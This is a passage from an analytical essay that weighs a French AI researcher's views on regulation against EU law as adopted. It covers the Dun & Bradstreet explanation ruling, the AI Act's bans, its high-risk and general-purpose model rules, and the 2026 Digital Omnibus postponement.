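Jean complained to de Maupeou in 2021 that no rule required companies to calculate explanations. The GDPR already entitled people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. Nannini recounts that legal scholars disagreed about whether this gave people a right to an explanation of the individual decision or only to general information about the system.

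The Court of Justice of the European Union settled the matter in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had automatically rated her a poor risk. The agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight, and claimed that trade secrecy excused it from saying more. According to the Vienna court that referred the case, this information even suggested that she was creditworthy, contrary to the agency's rating.

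The judges held that she had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency had applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be enough, because a customer could not follow them. The agency could not refuse on the grounds that its calculations were too complex to explain. It might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the case, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a company that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see.

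Under this ruling, an explanation must let the customer understand the decision well enough to contest it, a purpose that Jean's proposal leaves out. The Shapley values from the loan example would not be enough on their own, because they don't show the applicant whether to solve one problem or both. If the bank changed only one fact at a time, it would find no change that could have helped her, so it would have to try changing both together.

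The GDPR right covers decisions based solely on automated processing. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the court extended this to scores that another company relies on heavily when making a decision. The EU is phasing in the AI Act, whose Article 86 goes further by also covering decisions that people make based on an algorithm's output. Someone seriously affected by such a decision can ask the organisation using the system to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies to listed high-risk uses, including credit scoring. It excludes software that counts as high-risk only because it is a medical device, so a patient could not use Article 86 to learn why a program missed a tumour on her mammogram.

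Neither law prescribes a method of calculation. Pavlidis (2024) noted in *Unlocking the Black Box* that explainability is a basic principle of the AI Act, but that the techniques still had to be developed and tested in practice. Gyevnar and colleagues warned that companies might keep making poor automated decisions as long as they supplied some explanation, even one the person affected could not use. The Dun & Bradstreet ruling makes it harder for companies to rely on such explanations, since the customer can demand an account of what the agency actually did. But she still has to suspect that something is wrong and ask, and an explanation of her own score will not show whether the agency underrates women in general.

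## Jean's position on European regulation and what the EU adopted

The customer whom Dun & Bradstreet rated a poor risk could demand an explanation because EU law already covered her case. Jean wants lawmakers to be ready in the same way for later techniques. According to the publisher's summary, she would tame algorithms through flexible, anticipatory laws that sacrifice nothing to progress. The summary contains no example of such a law, but we can draw one from the case of the bank that scores loan applicants.

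A rigid law might forbid banks from using neural networks to score applicants. Banks could get around the law by switching to another technique, and a bank with a fair neural network would have to scrap it. A flexible law would instead require the bank to show that its model, whatever its type, does not refuse women more often than men with the same finances. Such a law is also anticipatory, because it would apply to techniques that nobody has invented yet.

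Both laws are regulation in the ordinary sense, since a legislature imposes a duty and can punish a bank that ignores it. Jean also wants binding rules, though taming differs from regulation in how lawmakers write them. She told de Maupeou that ethics could have become a selling point but had not, because the industry consists of a few very large companies for which an ethical stand is too great a financial risk. She gave the example of social networks that show people only what their group already likes. Engineers know how to prevent this, she said, but the networks' business model depends on it, so a law is needed.

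Flexible rules make compliance harder to judge, a drawback that Jean does not mention in her interviews. A bank can easily tell whether it uses a neural network, but it may have to guess which test of fairness a court will accept.

### The 2021 proposal and the case for bans

In 2021, Jean's model for regulation was the GDPR, which she called exemplary and balanced because it lets companies use personal data under rules, protects citizens, and allows data to move freely between EU countries. She also valued its influence on California, although California's privacy law mainly lets people opt out of the sale of their data, while the GDPR requires a company to have a legal ground before it uses the data at all.

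She was less enthusiastic about the AI regulation that the European Commission had proposed that April. She said that algorithms are a more abstract subject than data, and that the Commission had taken a "conservative" tone by classifying them according to risk. She did not explain "conservative", but she immediately warned against "ideological" bans in principle, so she probably meant that the Commission was too cautious.

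The interview also raised the question of whether "high-risk" algorithms would be prohibited, but they would still be allowed. *Proposition de règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2021), a response that the think tank Renaissance Numérique wrote with a research chair at Grenoble Alpes University, describes a pyramid of rules. The Commission wanted to ban four kinds of use, allow high-risk uses under strict conditions, and place few restrictions on the rest. Credit scoring was high-risk, so a bank could go on using it if the system met the conditions, which is close to what Jean was asking for.

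Jean argues against bans by citing facial recognition. She told de Maupeou that it creates a risk of mass surveillance in the street but is harmless when border officers use it to check biometric passports. The two uses also differ technically. If cameras scanned 50,000 passers-by a day and compared each face with a watch list of 1,000 people, they would make 50 million comparisons. If the software wrongly matched two different people once in a million comparisons, the police would get about 50 false alarms a day. A passport gate compares each traveller with a single photograph, so 50,000 travellers require only 50,000 comparisons, and a false match matters only if the traveller is an impostor.

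Better software could cut the 50 false alarms to five, but even a flawless system would recognise everyone on the list who walked to a demonstration or a clinic, and the police could keep adding names. Some uses threaten people's rights however accurate the software is, and greater accuracy can make the threat worse. Jean's tests and explanations would not help here, because the system would pass the tests.

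Safeguards can also fail in practice, as the written warnings on COMPAS scores did little for defendants like Loomis. The Commission's proposed ban on live facial recognition by police in public places had a similar weakness, because it made exceptions for preventing terrorist attacks, finding victims, and pursuing suspects for any of 32 offences. Renaissance Numérique warned that such wide exceptions could make the ban meaningless.

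The think tank's response drew on a seminar it had organised with Facebook and the research chair. The think tank also saw a danger in banning software for harm it might cause, since such harm is hard to assess and a ban could deprive people of a useful tool. But it acknowledged that a ban can protect people from later uses that nobody foresaw. For example, a government could feed passport photographs into street cameras if the law allowed it.

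Jean is right that banning facial recognition as a technique would be a mistake. But the Commission had proposed to ban particular uses, and her example, passport gates, was not among them. The example is therefore a good argument for narrow bans.

### What the EU adopted

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 with eight bans instead of four. In *Premier décryptage du règlement européen sur l'intelligence artificielle (AI Act)*, Ho-Dac (2024) traces the bans to EU values such as human dignity and freedom, but criticises the conditions and exceptions attached to each ban. Companies also have to judge for themselves whether a ban applies to their product.

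The final rules on facial recognition make the same distinction as Jean. The ban does not cover passport checks. Police may identify people live in public places only for listed purposes, such as finding a missing person or a suspect in certain serious crimes, and they normally need approval from a judge or an independent authority.

The ban on predicting crime covers only forecasts that a particular person will offend, and only if they rely solely on profiling or personality traits. A program like COMPAS, which also uses the person's criminal record, might fall outside the ban and count as high-risk instead. The ban generally doesn't cover forecasts of where burglaries will happen, like those of the French gendarmerie, because they don't assess individuals. Jean had called both kinds of forecast dangerous, so her criticism was broader than the ban, although she hadn't asked for one.

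The high-risk class covers AI in products that already need an independent safety check under EU law, such as many medical devices. It also covers 25 listed uses in eight areas, including credit, employment, policing and the courts. Developers of these systems must manage risks, check their training data, keep technical documentation and make human oversight possible. These duties closely match Jean's view that the law should govern how algorithms are developed, tested and used.

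The EU's rules fit less well with Jean's view that self-regulation has failed. For most uses on the high-risk list, the developer checks its own compliance, though authorities can inspect the system later and impose fines. A developer may even declare that a system on the list poses no significant risk and so is not high-risk. Ho-Dac questions whether the EU should have given companies so much freedom.

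The list includes software that helps a court research or interpret facts and law, or apply the law to the facts. A revived DataJust that suggested awards to judges would probably be high-risk. The same estimates sold to an insurer for private negotiations probably would not be, so a victim who settled before trial would not benefit from these duties.

The 2021 proposal had no category for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. It classified software by its intended use, but a model that can write a poem, a loan refusal or a police report has no single use. Lawmakers added the category late in the negotiations, after public use of generative AI had grown rapidly. Developers of these models must document them, and developers of the most powerful ones must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm to society.

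The law presumes that a model carries such risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetical operations. Engineers estimate this number with a rule of thumb:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens (fragments of text) takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the threshold. Doubling the text raises the total to 1.2 × 10²⁵, which is above it. The Commission can also add a model that falls below the threshold, and a developer whose model is above it can argue that the model is harmless. Jean favours flexible rules of this kind, but lawmakers wrote this one after ChatGPT had appeared, not in anticipation of it.

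### The burden on companies

Many European businesspeople consider the law a mistake. Victor Riparbelli, chief executive of the AI video company Synthesia, called it a "disaster" in *100/IA/Europe*, a French press supplement. The supplement also quotes Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, as saying that the United States produced 40 large foundation models in a year, China 15 and Europe three. In his editorial for *L'intelligence artificielle* (2025), a magazine issue from his political party, Horizons, former French prime minister Édouard Philippe blamed excessive regulation for Europe's delay.

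The AI Act can hardly explain Draghi's figures, which are for 2024, because its rules for general-purpose models did not apply until August 2025. Companies may have held back because they expected the rules, and older laws may have hindered them. But Philippe himself pointed out that Europe lacks America's venture capital and large institutional investors, which matter a lot to a company that needs hundreds of millions of euros to train a model. The complaint about regulation is more convincing for small companies with high-risk products, which have to pay for documentation and legal advice before they earn anything.

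Defenders of the law say that clear rules help business. Magnus Brunner, the European commissioner for internal affairs, argued in Axios' *Inside Europe's AI playbook* (2026) that the Act provides the "guardrails" needed for trust, while American companies face different rules from state to state. In Polytechnique Insights' *AI Act* (2025), the entrepreneur Jean de Bodinat maintains that companies gain an advantage by designing products around the law from the start. The article's evidence is a handful of success stories, such as the telecoms company Orange, which sorts more than two million job applications a year with AI and has people validate the results. Such stories can't show that compliance gives companies an advantage without a comparison with companies that ignored the rules. In the same article, the lawyer Solène Gérardin concedes that it is rarely "black and white" whether a system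 is high-risk.

Switzerland chose lighter rules. But Yaniv Benhamou, a member of a group preparing the country's AI legislation, expects that Switzerland will have to strengthen its anti-discrimination laws because of biased recruitment software, according to the Swiss press article *La surrégulation européenne agace les entrepreneurs*.

The Act may still spread abroad as Jean said the GDPR had. It applies to foreign companies that sell AI systems in the EU, and to some whose systems only produce results that people use there. Euronews' *Comment la loi européenne sur l’IA rebat les règles des entreprises* (2026) describes it as changing company rules from Washington to Tokyo, and We Demain's *Intelligence artificielle : et si l’Europe imposait ses règles au reste du monde ?* suggests it could repeat the GDPR's success. So far this mostly means that foreign companies obey European law in order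 to sell in Europe, not that foreign parliaments adopt similar laws.

### The postponement

In March 2023 an open letter called on AI laboratories to pause their most advanced work for six months. Olson (2025), in *Europe’s AI Law Needs a Smart Pause, Not a Stop*, noted that two years later a group of European corporate leaders wanted to pause the AI Act instead. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, largely met this demand by postponing the Act's duties for high-risk systems. Wery (2026), in *IA : que prévoit l’accord sur la simplification du règlement sur l'intelligence artificielle*, lists the amendment's other elements as simpler rules, an end to double regulation, and a ban on sexual deepfakes (fake sexual images of real people).

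| Rules | Original start | Start under the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| The eight bans of 2024 | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Listed high-risk uses, such as credit scoring and courts | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products under EU safety law | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Ban on AI for sexual deepfakes | None | 2 December 2026 |

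Some accounts of the timetable are confusing. The introduction to JSS's *AI Act : « Dès lors qu’un système d’IA (…) concerne des utilisateurs »* (2026), an interview in a French legal newspaper, lists the rules for high-risk systems among those that took effect on 2 August 2026. The Omnibus had postponed those rules six days earlier, but transparency rules for AI-generated content did begin to apply on 2 August.

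Banks will thus have to meet the high-risk duties for credit scoring more than six and a half years after the Commission proposed them. Jean told de Maupeou that the gap between the pace of technology and the pace of lawmaking was growing, and this timetable supports her claim. Yet the Commission had foreseen the right problems, since its 2021 list already included credit, recruitment and the courts. The law left the details of compliance to later technical standards and guidance so that it could keep up with technology, and the duties were delayed mainly because those documents were not ready.

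The EU can act faster when it wants to. The Omnibus took about eight months from proposal to entry into force, and the deepfake ban applied four months later, though it responded to tools already in use rather than anticipating them. Jean's own company may benefit from the postponement, since software that analyses mammograms would probably fall under the 2028 date.

### Jean's later views

Jean still opposes slowing AI down. In 2021 she told de Maupeou that a slowdown could leave "us" behind and keep people from enjoying the benefits. In a conversation with Philippe for Horizons in March 2025, she explained why she had not signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause. She asked why the pause should last six months and not a year, and how anyone could verify that developers had stopped.

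These are good practical objections, but her description of the letter was inaccurate. She said it called for a halt to AI research and development, whereas it concerned only the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. She also said hardly any AI scientists had signed, but the signatories included Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best known.

Esprit's *Moratoire artificiel* (2023) agrees with Jean that it is naive to expect every programmer to switch off the computer, but adds that a moratorium would let lawmakers adopt rules before the technology arrived. Jean asks for this kind of anticipation but offers no other way to give legislators more time, though she does suggest how they could use their time better. When the Horizons interviewer reminded her that the book speaks of political leaders' "duty to understand algorithmic science", she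 replied that leaders need not master the mathematics, but that governments and local authorities should employ advisers with real scientific expertise in AI.

Jean told Philippe that apocalyptic predictions distract people from present harms, including discrimination, environmental damage, threats to democracy and changes to work. She repeated her distrust of such predictions to BNP Paribas Personal Finance in January 2026. Her position is not entirely consistent, because she argues that nobody can predict AI's effect on jobs when nobody knows which technologies will appear within a year, but she told Philippe flatly that AI will not exterminate humanity. If the future is that uncertain, she needs a separate argument for ruling out extermination.

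Her view of the GDPR also shifted in emphasis. In 2021 she praised its balance, but in 2025 she called it a "liberal" text, designed above all to make European personal data easier to use. She is only half right, because the GDPR's first article sets out two aims, protecting people's rights and letting data move freely. She blamed the failure to share data on a lack of effort, and cited the separate Covid apps that European countries had built. When people tell her that the GDPR stops them from doing something, she answers that it authorises them. The law removes some barriers between countries, but it does not make French and German hospitals record data in the same format.

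In the 2026 interview, Jean said that people should keep their phones for longer and choose their tools with care, but that only decisions by states would have a real effect worldwide. She also quoted an article she had written with her friend Erwan Le Noan: "the norm extinguishes creativity, whereas constraint reveals it". She was talking about the energy and money that large models consume, not about the AI Act. She expected these limits to slow progress for a while and then push engineers to invent more efficient models and computers. No such slowdown had appeared by December 2026.

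Jean is not known to have commented directly on the AI Act as adopted. The closest evidence is her answer when Horizons asked how Europe could remain competitive in AI. She called for better-targeted public money, large European databases, more trained specialists, a policy to attract foreign talent, and nuclear energy to power the computers. She did not ask for lighter rules, although Philippe did in his editorial in the same issue.
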